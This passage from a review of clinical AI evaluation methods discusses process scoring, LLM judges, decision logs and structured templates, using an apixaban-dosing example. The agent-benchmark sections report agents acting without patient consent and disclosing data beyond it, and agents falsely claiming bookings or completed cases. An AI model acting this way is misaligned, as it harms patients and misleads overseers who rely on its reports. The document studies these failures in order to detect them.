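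In the multi-turn setting, where models had to ask for the facts, the cost was on average 27 points higher and accuracy 40.5 points lower than when they read the complete case. Some of the fall in accuracy is due to format, as GPT-5.4 completed only 75% of the conversations in the required form. But the multi-turn setting is also closer to the apixaban problem, because a model that isn't given the complete case can fail to ask for the patient's weight.

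To check the cost formula against human opinion, two annotators compared 200 pairs of model pathways and chose the pathway in each pair that was closer to the reference. The formula's choices matched theirs 90% of the time, as often as the annotators' choices matched each other. This is good evidence that the formula measures closeness to the reference. The annotators did not say which pathway was safer, so the objection about decisive steps remains unanswered.

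### Must-do and must-not criteria

Chatrath and colleagues score an investigation against a checklist instead of a sequence. For each of their 25 audit questions, clinicians wrote four to nine things a system must do and three to eight it must not do, and gave each a weight of 1 or 2. The process score is:

score = (weights of must-do items met − weights of must-not items committed) / total weight of must-do items

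A negative score counts as zero. An LLM judge marks each item using the final report and a log of the system's actions, and credits a claimed check only if the log supports it.

A hypothetical checklist for apixaban could have four must-do items worth 7 points in total: find a measured weight (2), check creatinine (2), check for active bleeding (2) and check for interacting drugs (1). It could also deduct 2 points for stating a weight that is not in the record. System A does the three checks but finds no weight and writes "weight 68 kg" anyway, so it scores (5 − 2) / 7 = 0.43. System B does the same checks and does not mention weight, so it scores 5 / 7 = 0.71. Both recommend 5 mg, and the patient turns out to weigh 70 kg.

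Another reported measure, "defect-free accuracy", counts an answer only if it is correct and the system did none of the must-not items. System A would fail this test and system B would pass, although neither had her weight. The name slightly overstates what the measure checks, because skipping a required step does not count as a defect. A designer can catch the most important omissions by also writing them as prohibitions, such as "must not give a dose while the weight is unknown".

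CliniCARE-Bench has 750 cases, 30 for each of 25 questions, drawn from real de-identified records at one academic medical centre. A system can answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate" because data are missing, or "indeterminate" because the case is medically ambiguous. The 16 systems tested answered 65.3% to 76.1% of cases correctly. Their defect-free accuracy, which counts only correct answers reached without a prohibited shortcut, was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower, so between one in sixteen and one in five correct answers involved such a shortcut.

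The size of the drop varied enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.5 fell from 76.1% to 71.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7%, close to the leaders, to 57.9%, below most of the other models. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna cost about the same to run and were within half a point of each other on accuracy, so a hospital comparing only correct answers would have no reason to prefer either. Their process scores, however, were 65.2% and 75.2%.

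All 16 systems also gave definite answers too readily. When the right verdict was "indeterminate", they gave a definite answer in 21% to 55% of cases. They made the opposite mistake, declining to answer a question that the record settled, in only 7% to 17%. The error in the original apixaban note is of the first kind.

One case shows why it helps to score the answer and the process separately. A patient with cirrhosis came in with confusion from liver disease and had fluid in the abdomen. The record contained no test of the fluid, so the correct verdict on whether an infection there had triggered the confusion was "indeterminate". Thirteen systems gave a definite verdict, and seven of them answered that infection was excluded. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the missing test but still answered "no". Three systems gave the correct verdict but met none of the must-do items. All three still count as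 defect-free because they committed no must-not item.

The reference verdicts came mostly from AI. Three systems voted on each case, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. In a sample of 70 cases with a majority verdict, a clinician agreed with it 91% of the time. The clinicians worked from the systems' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three systems missed. GPT-5.5, the most accurate system in the test, was also one of the three voters and the main judge of the process items. Its vote was not needed for a majority in the 556 unanimous cases, but these roles are still a reason not to read much into its narrow lead.

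### Weighting steps by clinical importance

A wider range of weights is another way to keep an average from hiding a decisive step. In July 2026, Ismail, Chen and Merali tried this in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios in their own specialties, drafted an ideal answer to each, and broke the answers into 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The researchers then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

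All three models met every criterion for style and seven of the eight for following instructions. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini each met only 32.4% of the critical criteria, and Claude met 41.7%. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model. In a heart-failure case, for example, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models kept the admission diagnosis and did not use the result. In a case of ruptured aortic aneurysm, none wrote that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped during transfer. A reader can easily overlook this omission because the missing item is an instruction not to act.

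The study exaggerates how much better the models did on polish than on substance. The researchers kept a scenario only if the models' average score was below 60%. Critical criteria carry about 70% of the total weight, so choosing low-scoring scenarios comes close to choosing scenarios in which models miss critical criteria. Pass rates were no better for criteria of middling importance (24% to 46% for weights 3 and 4), so apart from the easy, lowest-weighted items, the models did not do worse as importance rose. There were only five style criteria and ten trivial ones. One obstetric scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. Without it, the share of critical criteria that every model missed falls from 51% to 31%.

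The study is more useful as a demonstration of a method than as an estimate of how often models fail. Separate weighted criteria expose omissions that a single overall rating might hide. But an output that misses one critical item and meets every other criterion still gets a high total, so a designer may want to make a few items compulsory and fail any output that lacks one.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

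All three methods can use an LLM to judge whether an output meets a criterion, because paying clinicians to read thousands of outputs is too expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. Among those that compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. Judges can favour longer answers, the first answer in a pair, fluent but weak reasoning, and outputs from related models. The bias towards fluency is especially a problem here, because the judge has to catch fluent notes that omit a step. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a judge will decline to give a verdict when it lacks the basis for one.

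Agreement also depends on the criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped little. The paper sensibly recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. A judge that reliably recognises clear writing may be poor at detecting a missing question about bleeding.

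Ismail and colleagues report much better figures, with their LLM judges agreeing with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. Because the models failed most criteria, a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed about 62% of the time, so the judges were clearly distinguishing met criteria from unmet ones. However, clinicians reconsidered any rating that at least two of the three judges disputed, which may have raised the agreement.

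Clinicians disagree as well, often about omissions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical LLMs, compared AI judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. On a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, where random guessing gets about 0.5, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76 and the researchers' own judge model 0.83. The hard cases were often answers that sounded plausible but left an emergency threshold, a drug limit or a follow-up plan implicit. Two doctors could easily differ on whether "monitor renal function as appropriate" meets a criterion that requires a creatinine test within a week.

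*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) tested whether LLMs could write the scoring criteria in addition to applying them. In its first four experiments, the rankings from clinicians' rubrics agreed more with one another (median rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.57) than with the rankings from the LLM's rubrics (0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, the LLM's rubrics matched individual clinicians' rubrics at least as well as those matched one another, partly because the clinicians agreed less as the outputs became more alike in quality.

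Disagreement between judges can help identify criteria that need rewriting, though. When Chatrath and colleagues had five LLM judges mark the same investigations, the judges disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria. The most disputed criteria were ones an independent expert had already flagged as under-specified, so the fault lay at least as much in the written pathway as in the judges. The researchers sent those criteria back for rewriting.

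Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when omissions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 notes lack a weight, and a judge classifies 95% of each kind of note correctly. It catches 19 of the 20, but it also flags 49 of the 980 notes that include a weight, so almost three-quarters of its flags are wrong. A simple rule is better for questions it can settle, such as whether the record contains a dated weight. CliniCARE-Bench uses rules to confirm that a cited record exists and a judge to decide whether the record supports the claim.

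### Invented cases and several valid pathways

Invented cases let researchers test thousands of pathways without using patients' records, and they come with a known answer, but they are tidier than real cases. For MEGA-CDP, GPT-5.2 wrote each case from a single route through the tree and was told to include every fact on the route and nothing else. The tested model therefore never had to pick out the weight from forty other numbers. In the multi-turn setting, an LLM playing the patient must answer "yes" or "no" to every question and makes up a consistent answer if the case does not contain one, so the weight cannot be missing.

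The case and its answer key also share a source, so if GPT-5.2 misread a guideline, the tree, the case and the answer key could all contain the same error and still agree. The researchers found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the routes and 1% of the cases derived from 500 guidelines, but they looked mainly for contradictions between tree, route and case, and might have missed a shared misreading. CliniCARE-Bench avoids this problem by using real records, but its cases come from one medical centre and deliberately include many with no clear answer, so its error rates do not apply to an ordinary ward.

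Good care often has more than one acceptable route, but a reference pathway usually contains only one. This is why the calculation above penalises a harmless change of order more than a missing weight. MEGA-CDP acknowledges that its pathways are not a complete set of valid workflows. A better specification fixes the order only where it matters. The bleeding check has to come before the first tablet, and the weight before the dose, but age, weight and creatinine can come in any order. Must-do lists handle this easily because they impose no order unless an item specifies one.

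Valid alternatives can differ in substance too. In the obstetric scenario from Ismail and colleagues, the patient had pre-eclampsia and severe asthma. Labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, can narrow the airways. The clinicians' criterion required the model to call it a *relative* contraindication and weigh its benefits against the risk. All three models called it simply contraindicated and failed a critical item, but a cautious clinician might defend their answer.

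Justified exceptions are the hardest part to write down. The doctor who recorded an estimated weight for a patient with a broken hip would fail a criterion that requires a measured one. An author can add that exception, but no list will cover every good reason to depart from a pathway. Experts also disagree on cases that have a full written specification. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 CliniCARE-Bench cases reached the same verdict on 80% of them. A low score is therefore a good reason for a clinician to review the case, but is not enough on its own to conclude that the care was wrong.

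## Checking the route by which a correct result was reached

When a clinician reviews a questionable case, the finished note is weak evidence of how the system reached its result. An 82-year-old's note that reads "weight 70 kg, apixaban 5 mg twice daily" would look the same whether the weight was invented, out of date, or genuine but received on Tuesday, after the system chose the dose on Monday.

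### What to log

To tell these histories apart, a hospital needs a record of the route made while the system was working. A useful log has at least these entries:

| Entry | Details to keep | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | The value, its source and the time when the system could first see it | 70 kg, ward scales, visible from Tuesday 09:10 |
| Tool calls | The request, its exact details and the result | Search for a weight, Monday 15:58, nothing found |
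| Decisions | Every version with its time, including versions the system later replaced | 5 mg twice daily, Monday 16:00 |
| Permissions | Who gave permission, to whom, for what and when | The prescriber approves the 5 mg prescription, Tuesday 11:30 |

A reviewer can see from these entries that the system chose 5 mg about 17 hours before it had the patient's weight. The record of the failed search is also worth keeping, because without it a reviewer couldn't tell whether the system had looked for a weight and found none or had never looked.

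The time when evidence became visible can differ from the time of the event. If a nurse takes blood at 08:00 and the laboratory releases the creatinine result at 11:00, a dose chosen at 09:00 cannot be based on that result. Ordinary hospital records often don't show when evidence became visible. When Chen and colleagues reconstructed 96 admissions from one hospital's records, they had to infer the timing of about a third of the evidence items.

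The software around the model should write the log, not the model. If the model writes it, an entry such as "09:10, weight checked" may be false, like any other sentence the model produces.

### Replaying an admission one decision at a time

Chen and colleagues used timed evidence to audit AI decisions in 300 cases. The cases were 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV (a database of de-identified US hospital records) and 108 from ASCENT, a public set of teaching cases.

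For the Chinese admissions, an LLM first split the written account of each stay into events. Each event came with a word-for-word quotation and the day staff could have known about it. If the timing was unclear, the researchers used the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold evidence from the AI system rather than reveal it too early. They also hid the doctors' assessments, plans and diagnoses.

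The replay stops at a checkpoint at admission and at another on each later day with new results, after the results arrive and before the doctors act on them. At each checkpoint, the system receives the evidence released so far and its own earlier decisions. It then gives a working diagnosis, recommends tests and treatments, and indicates whether the patient should stay in hospital. At the last checkpoint, it gives a final diagnosis. Because the replay follows the real admission, the system gets no result for a test the doctors never ordered, even if it requests that test.

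Holding back later evidence mattered a great deal. The researchers also ran the Chinese cases with the complete record visible at every checkpoint, and asked for the decision that was right on that day. In 51.2% of the intermediate decisions, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. The main evidence comes from the random four-character code on every item. A decision dated Tuesday that cites the code of a Thursday result must have used that later result. A count based on the codes alone gave 52.8%.

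With the complete record, 90.9% of the intermediate decisions named the patient's eventual diagnosis, slightly more than the 87.4% in the replay. But an LLM judge rated only 41.9% of them defensible on the evidence available that day, compared with 69.7% in the replay. An evaluator who checked only the diagnosis would have preferred the complete record, even though fewer of its decisions were rated defensible.

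### Rating validity and harm

The reviewers split each decision into parts, such as a diagnosis, a test or a discharge plan, and rated every part on two scales.

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unacceptable | None |
| 1 | Suboptimal but defensible | Mild: minor or easily reversible |
| 2 | Acceptable | Moderate: clinically significant, such as a harmful delay in treatment |
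| 3 | (not used) | Severe: a credible risk of death, permanent disability or irreversible organ injury |

Each decision gets the lowest validity score and the highest harm score among its parts, so several sensible tests cannot offset one dangerous omission. The researchers call a decision "potentially unsafe" if its harm score is 2 or 3. They score validity and harm separately because a pointless blood test can be unacceptable but harmless, and a defensible treatment can still be risky. An omission counts only if the action was due at that checkpoint, so reviewers don't count the same missing test every day.

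An LLM judge scored every decision. It had the patient's final diagnosis and a physician-written guide to the dangers of that disease, but its instructions were to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. People with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of 300 of the 1,289 complete routes. Three of them scored each decision independently, and the median became the reference rating. If their scores were far apart (for example, 0, 1 and 3 for harm), a senior physician decided.

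The sample deliberately included more of the routes that the judge had flagged, so the researchers gave each sampled route a weight *w*, the number of routes it stood for. The physician-calibrated rate is:

rate = sum of (w × E × U) / sum of (w × E)

E is 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if at least one earlier decision was potentially unsafe and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 routes all end in an acceptable diagnosis, and the judge flags 800 of them. Reviewers check 80 of the flagged routes and find 40 unsafe, then check 10 of the 200 unflagged routes and find one unsafe. Each flagged route in the sample represents 10 routes and each unflagged one represents 20, so the estimated unsafe share is (40 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 1,000 = 42%. The judge's flags alone would give 80%. In the real data, the judge rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5%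 under the reference standard.

### Unsafe routes to acceptable diagnoses

In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the routes that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The table gives the calibrated results for all three sources, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Among routes with an acceptable final diagnosis | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
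|---|---|---|---|
| At least one potentially unsafe decision | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) |
| At least one clinically unacceptable decision | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |
| Potentially unsafe, same three systems on every source | 63.6% | 76.2% | 39.6% |

These figures are reviewers' estimates of what could foreseeably have happened if staff had followed a recommendation or left out a required action, not injury rates. No patient received care from the systems, and on a real ward a doctor might have given the missing drug anyway. The audit also did not score the hospitals' own doctors in the same way, so it cannot show whether the AI systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

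The first row of the table is a poor basis for comparing the three sources. Data permissions prevented GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest models in the audit, from running on MIMIC-IV, and they did not run on ASCENT either. The three systems that ran on every source were much smaller open-weight models, and with only those three, the gap between the Chinese hospital and MIMIC-IV shrinks from 21 points to about 13. Cases also differed in length. MIMIC-IV cases averaged 5.8 checkpoints and ASCENT cases only 2.7, so an ASCENT route had fewer chances to go wrong. Length does not fully explain the differences, though, because in 40.5% of the Chinese hospital's routes with an acceptable diagnosis, a potentially unsafe decision had already occurred by the second intermediate checkpoint.

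Stronger models did better, but their final diagnosis was still a poor guide to whether the route was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in an estimated 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of the routes to those diagnoses included a potentially unsafe decision. Gemma-3-27B got the diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but also took unsafe routes more often. Some systems made new unsafe decisions after the researchers corrected their first error, so catching one bad decision does not ensure that the rest of the route is safe.

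The exact percentages deserve less confidence than the general finding. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the reviewers also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an omission look more obvious. A hospital that repeated the audit with its own physicians could easily get a rate 10 or 20 percentage points away from 55.2%.

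### Checking permission at each action

The systems in that audit only recommended actions. An agent that can contact people and submit forms may also act without consent, and a list of its clinical decisions would not show that it had done so.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents on patient advocacy, the administrative work of obtaining care after a clinician has recommended it. The benchmark has 47 simulated "worlds" based on real cases. In one case, a patient needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order the walker. The benchmark does not test diagnosis or the choice of treatment.

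The agent writes its requests in ordinary language, and an LLM matches each request to an operation that the insurer, clinic or other party offers. Conventional software then checks whether the agent has the necessary permission at that moment, whether it has confirmed the facts it is using, and whether the world's rules prohibit the action. Each permission is specific to a recipient and purpose. Consent to contact the insurer about the walker does not cover contacting the repair shop, and consent given after the records have been sent does not authorize sending them.

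Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each world, a total of 1,974 runs. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those runs (28%). In 164 they lacked a permission, in 126 they acted or sent a message without the necessary evidence, and in 88 they did something prohibited. Some runs had more than one kind of violation. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest worlds to 45% in the hardest.

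Claude Opus 5 completed 81.6% of its runs, the highest rate of any model, but it broke a rule in 36% of those. GPT-5.6 Terra completed only 53.9% and broke a rule in 14% of those. Which model is better depends on whether a failed request or an unauthorised disclosure is worse, so a hospital needs to see both the completion rates and the rates of rule-breaking to choose between them.

One run shows how small the error can be. A patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office. The agent ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed when the consent expired and how to revoke it, without asking him. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing a consent that covered only the primary care office. The scooter request made progress,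 but a summary reading "patient consent obtained" would have been only partly true.

When the same model completed the same world both with and without a violation, the run with the violation was six steps longer on average, so the agents were not saving effort by skipping steps. Many agents had read the benchmark's guidance on consent. Within each model, 29% of runs in which the agent read the guidance had a permission failure, compared with 39% of runs in which it did not. Planning may be a larger part of the problem, because two models broke far fewer rules when the researchers gave them a verified route.

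The benchmark's rules partly reflect its designers' choices. In seven hard worlds, agents reached all the outcomes in 52 runs but broke a rule every time, usually by missing the same permission. These runs make up a fifth of all successful runs with violations. No human took the test, but an experienced human advocate might also have missed some of those permissions or thought them unnecessary. However, the software did not score 134 further rules about conduct because they require judgement, so 28% could also be too low.

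### Claims that the work is done

A tool log is most useful when an agent reports something that never happened. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios, in which agents helped simulated patients with tasks such as booking appointments and renewing prescriptions. Two LLM judges read each conversation together with the tool calls and their results, so they could check whether an agent that claimed to have booked an appointment had actually done so.

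Agents built on Qwen3-Next-80B frequently reported bookings and refills when no tool had run, while the strongest models never did. General ability does not fully explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-120B, also among the weaker models overall, rarely falsely reported a completed task and usually offered the patient a workaround.

In a subtler error, the booking tool sometimes returned the nearest free slot instead of the time the patient had asked for, and the agent confirmed it without noticing. A log of tool names alone would not show this error, because the tool ran and an appointment was booked. To catch it, a reviewer needs the patient's request, the details the agent sent and the result it got back.

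An action can also match the request exactly and still come too early in the pathway. Depending on the model, 93% to 100% of conversations passed on task completion, but only 32% to 88% passed on triage, which covers asking about symptoms and choosing the right urgency of care. Agents often carried out an administrative request without any clinical screening. If a patient with new chest pain asks for an appointment, correctly booking one for next Thursday may be dangerous because it could delay urgent care.

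These pass rates depend on scores from LLM judges, which were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of the conversations checked, depending on which quality was rated. Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because one point can separate a pass from a fail.

The advocacy agents in BABA-Bench made false claims of completion more often. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Even Claude Opus 5, the most reliable model on this measure, was wrong in 12% of such claims. This is compatible with the better result for strong models in PatientAgentBench, because an advocacy case took dozens of steps and an agent could do everything it described but still leave a required delivery unconfirmed. Designers therefore need to check the closing summary against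 both the tool log and the list of required outcomes.

### Correct answers from invalid analyses

A tool log can be complete and accurate even if the agent used the wrong data. In the apixaban case, the agent might use a real weight recorded at an admission three years ago.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinLens*, looked for errors of this kind in 126 data-analysis tasks based on patients' records. Along with its answer, the agent had to submit its intermediate work, including tables of the patients and admissions used and how it had lined up events in time. An automatic evaluator compared this work with a hidden reference solution, checking that the agent had used the right patient, the right hospital stay or study, and the right time window, and that its analysis was valid.

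The researchers examined ten set-ups in detail, combining two models with five ways of organising an agent. These produced 194 correct answers in 1,260 attempts, but only 83 came from a fully valid workflow. The strongest system in the wider comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, answered 68 of the 126 tasks correctly, 37 of them with a valid workflow.

The 111 invalid workflows are less alarming than they sound. About half (55) appear to come from a single type of task, in which the agents named the right pattern after selecting the wrong hospital episodes. Another 51 failed because the agent's predictive model performed too poorly, which is closer to doing a step badly than to skipping it. All 194 correct answers came from four of the 20 task types, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were historically difficult. The tasks also involved retrospective analysis rather than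 bedside care. The study is good evidence that an answer can be correct even when the agent chose the wrong data, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen on a ward.

When a result is correct despite an error, the checks also cannot show whether the error could have made it wrong. An outdated weight record makes no difference for an 82-year-old whose creatinine already qualifies her for the lower dose of apixaban, but it could lead to the wrong dose for one whose creatinine is normal. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by working out the correct dose for other plausible weights. The route needs fixing in both cases, but more urgently in the second.

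### What each log can reveal

| Study | What the log contains | What a reviewer can find | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The evidence released by each checkpoint, and every decision | Decisions that were unsafe on the evidence of that day | What would have happened to the patient, and the results of tests nobody ran |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Each action, with the permissions and confirmed facts at that moment | The exact step at which an agent exceeded its consent or lacked evidence | Misconduct that requires judgement to recognise, and whether the care was clinically right |
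| Vatanparvar and colleagues | The conversation, the tool calls and their results | Claimed actions that never ran, and actions with the wrong details | Problems that both LLM judges overlook |
| Zhu and colleagues | Intermediate tables, time windows and statistics | Use of the wrong patient, hospital stay or period | Whether a correct answer was lucky |

A hospital would probably want to combine these, because a prescribing agent can go wrong in all four ways. The reviewer still needs the pathway's list of required steps, since a skipped step usually leaves no log entry.

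Even a combined log covers only what passes through the system. If a nurse guesses that a patient weighs 70 kg and types it in, the log will show a dated weight from the right admission, available before the system chose the dose. The entry will look correct even though nobody weighed the patient. The hospital can reduce this risk by taking weights from connected scales, or by having staff mark whether they measured or estimated them.

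A log can show that the system retrieved a patient's weight without showing that the weight affected the dose. A tester can check this by changing the weight from 70 kg to 58 kg, running the case again, and seeing whether the dose falls to 2.5 mg.

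## Designing a structured template and enforcing its format

Rerunning a case with a different patient weight can show that a system ignores weight, but only after the system has answered. A structured template can require the system to account for the weight before it gives a dose. Whether the template does this depends largely on which entries it permits.

### Four places for a template

Designers can apply a template to the information a system receives, to its instructions, to its intermediate work or to its final output.

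| Template for | In the apixaban case | Mismatch it can reduce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A request form that staff cannot submit until they enter a weight or mark it as missing | A decision made before its evidence | Someone types in a guess |
| Prompt | Standing instructions to look for bleeding, interacting drugs and a recent weight | Omitted steps | The model overlooks an instruction |
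| Intermediate work | The model goes through each dose criterion before it names a dose | A decision made before its evidence | The model has already settled on 5 mg and writes the criteria to fit |
| Final output | A note with separate fields for the weight, its date and its source | Omitted steps, and steps reported but not done | The model fills the fields with invented details |

Structured templates and format enforcement do not stop an agent from acting without permission. An "approved by" field only records a claim of approval, so the hospital also needs software that holds back the prescription until a prescriber signs it. The order of entries in a template can also differ from the order of events. A note can list the bleeding check above the first tablet even if the patient took the tablet first.

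Templates can also interfere with one another. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a stepwise reasoning template that worked well alone lost its benefit inside a longer prompt that also included instructions to give the conclusion first. Many hospitals like notes that open with the recommendation, but the model doesn't have to write it first, because software can move it to the top afterwards.

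### Letting a model choose the questions

Clinicians usually decide what a template includes. McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Asking the Right Questions*, tested whether LLMs could do this for Stanford's eConsult service, through which primary care doctors send written questions to specialists. Specialists had written 145 templates listing what the referring doctor should include, such as symptoms, drugs and test results. The researchers used 20 templates to tune their prompts. For the other 125, they gave six models only the specialty and the condition and asked each to produce the list.

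OpenAI's o3 had the highest coverage, including 92.2% of the items in the specialists' templates, but its own templates had 2.58 times as many items. When the researchers shortened them to the length of the specialists' templates, keeping only the items ranked most important, o3's coverage fell to 60.4%. Kimi K2 covered less than o3 at full length (78.2%) but more after the cut (69.5%). Coverage was high in nephrology (97.4%) and much lower in pain medicine (68.2%) and psychiatry (61.5%), where more of the relevant history is narrative.

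The specialists' templates averaged only eight items, which may have been too few and so made o3 look worse than it was. In a separate test on 20 new topics, doctors on the research team judged that 18 of the roughly 25 items in o3's average template were necessary, and they added just 1.2 items per template. An LLM therefore seems useful for drafting a template, but a clinician should shorten the draft, because a busy doctor filling in a form for starting apixaban may never reach the patient's weight if it is question 19 of 25.

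### The apixaban template in two versions

A hospital might start with a note template that has a single free-text heading, "Renal function and dose". For the 82-year-old with no recorded weight, the model could write: "Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, renal function stable. Apixaban 5 mg twice daily." The section is complete, and its statement about her kidneys is true. But the heading draws attention to creatinine, which is only one of the three dose criteria, and nothing in the section shows that her weight is missing.

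A stricter version has a separate field for each criterion, and each field has a value, a date and a source. It also permits "not available" as a value. Filled in for the same patient on the Monday, it would look like this:

| Field | Value | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 82 | Monday | Date of birth in the record |
| Weight | Not available | Searched Monday 15:58 | No entry found |
| Serum creatinine | 1.2 mg/dL | Monday | Hospital laboratory |
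| Apixaban dose | None yet: weight needed | Monday | Dose rule |

The dose field permits only "5 mg twice daily", "2.5 mg twice daily", or "none yet" followed by the missing fact. Which entry is allowed depends on *m*, the number of criteria the patient is known to meet, and *u*, the number still unknown.

- If *m* is 2 or 3, the dose is 2.5 mg, whatever the missing facts turn out to be.
- If *m* + *u* is 0 or 1, the dose is 5 mg, because the patient cannot reach two criteria.
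- Otherwise, a missing fact could change the dose, and the template allows none.

The 82-year-old meets the age criterion and her weight is unknown, so *m* = 1, *u* = 1, and she gets no dose until somebody weighs her. If her creatinine were 1.6, *m* would be 2 and the template would allow 2.5 mg without a weight. A simpler rule that blocked the dose whenever any field was empty would still delay her treatment, even though her weight could not change the dose. Staff who meet many such blocks may start entering a plausible weight to get past them.

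The date and source fields are meant to make a wrong entry easier to catch. The date shows when a weight is three years old, and the source field can distinguish a reading on ward scales from a doctor's estimate. An extra field would record the reason for an estimate, such as a broken hip that kept the patient off the scales. An entry of "Not available" also needs a date, as evidence that the system searched.

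This template covers only the dose rule. A full version would need fields for active bleeding and interacting drugs. The bleeding field should also block the prescription when the answer is unknown, because nobody can work around a missing bleeding status as they sometimes can with a missing weight.

### Asking for the format in the prompt

To make a template usable by software, designers write it as a schema, which defines the fields, the type of value in each and the permitted values. The model's output is usually in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field name with its value. The simplest way to get this output is to put the schema in the prompt and tell the model to return only JSON that matches it.

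In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often three small models followed a required output schema. They asked the models to improve the wording of 70 admission notes, written by nurse practitioners at a hospital in Taiwan, without changing any clinical facts. Each answer had to contain four fields: the revised note, a summary of changes, missing or unclear information, and safety concerns. Each model processed every note three times with the schema only in the prompt and three times with software enforcing it, for a total of 1,260 runs.

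When only the prompt specified the format, the two models based on Llama 3 gave valid output at the first attempt for 67 to 69 of the 70 notes in each run. Mistral-7B did so for 52 to 55, and 13 to 15 of its notes still failed after a retry. Seven notes passed in some of Mistral's runs and failed in others, so a hospital that tested each note only once would have missed some of the notes that can fail. When the software enforced the schema, all three models produced valid output for all 70 notes in every run.

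The format of the prompt may partly explain Mistral's poor result. The local software for Mistral did not accept a separate system prompt, so the researchers put the instructions in the same message as the note. When they did the same with one of the Llama models, the share of its first attempts that were invalid rose from 1.7% to 7.9%.

The valid outputs still lost a lot of content. With the schema enforced, a median of 70% of a note's numbers reappeared in the revised version for Mistral, 43% for one Llama model and 33% for the other. For the last model, enforcement shortened the notes and increased the loss of numbers. This is worrying because a number on an admission note may be a weight or a creatinine result. However, the count is crude because it misses numbers written directly against their units, so changing "5 mg" to "5mg" would register as a loss. No clinician checked what had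 disappeared.

### Constrained decoding

The enforcement in that study took place during generation. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the schema. An LLM writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. The software intervenes between these two steps:

1. It works out which tokens the schema permits at this point.
2. It sets the probability of all the others to zero.
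3. It divides each remaining probability by their total, *Z*, so that they again add up to 1.
4. The model's next token comes from this reduced list, and the process repeats.

Suppose the model reaches the weight field for the 82-year-old and the record contains no weight. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to "not available", 0.06 to a number in the seventies and 0.04 to a number in the sixties. (A real model would need several tokens for each, but the principle is the same.) If the schema permits "not available", *Z* is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. If the schema permits only numbers, *Z* is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, so the probability of a weight in the seventies rises to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6 and that of a weight in the sixties rises to 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. The model is then certain to output a weight that isn't in the record, even though it originally gave "not available" a probability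 of 0.90.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive the general result. If the model's prompt and prior reasoning stay the same, and the schema permits the correct answer, then

accuracy with the constraint = accuracy without it / *Z\**

where *Z\** is the product of the values of *Z* at each step on the way to the correct answer. Since *Z\** cannot exceed 1, the constraint cannot reduce accuracy, and it raises accuracy whenever it blocks a wrong token that the model might have chosen. If the schema excludes the correct answer, the accuracy is zero.

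The proof is sound but narrower than it may appear. It counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so some of the gain comes from that definition. It also takes the reasoning as given, so it does not cover a model that has to reason inside the format. Its most useful lesson for a clinical template is that every field must have a permitted value for each situation that can occur, including when nobody did the step.

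### Validation and repair

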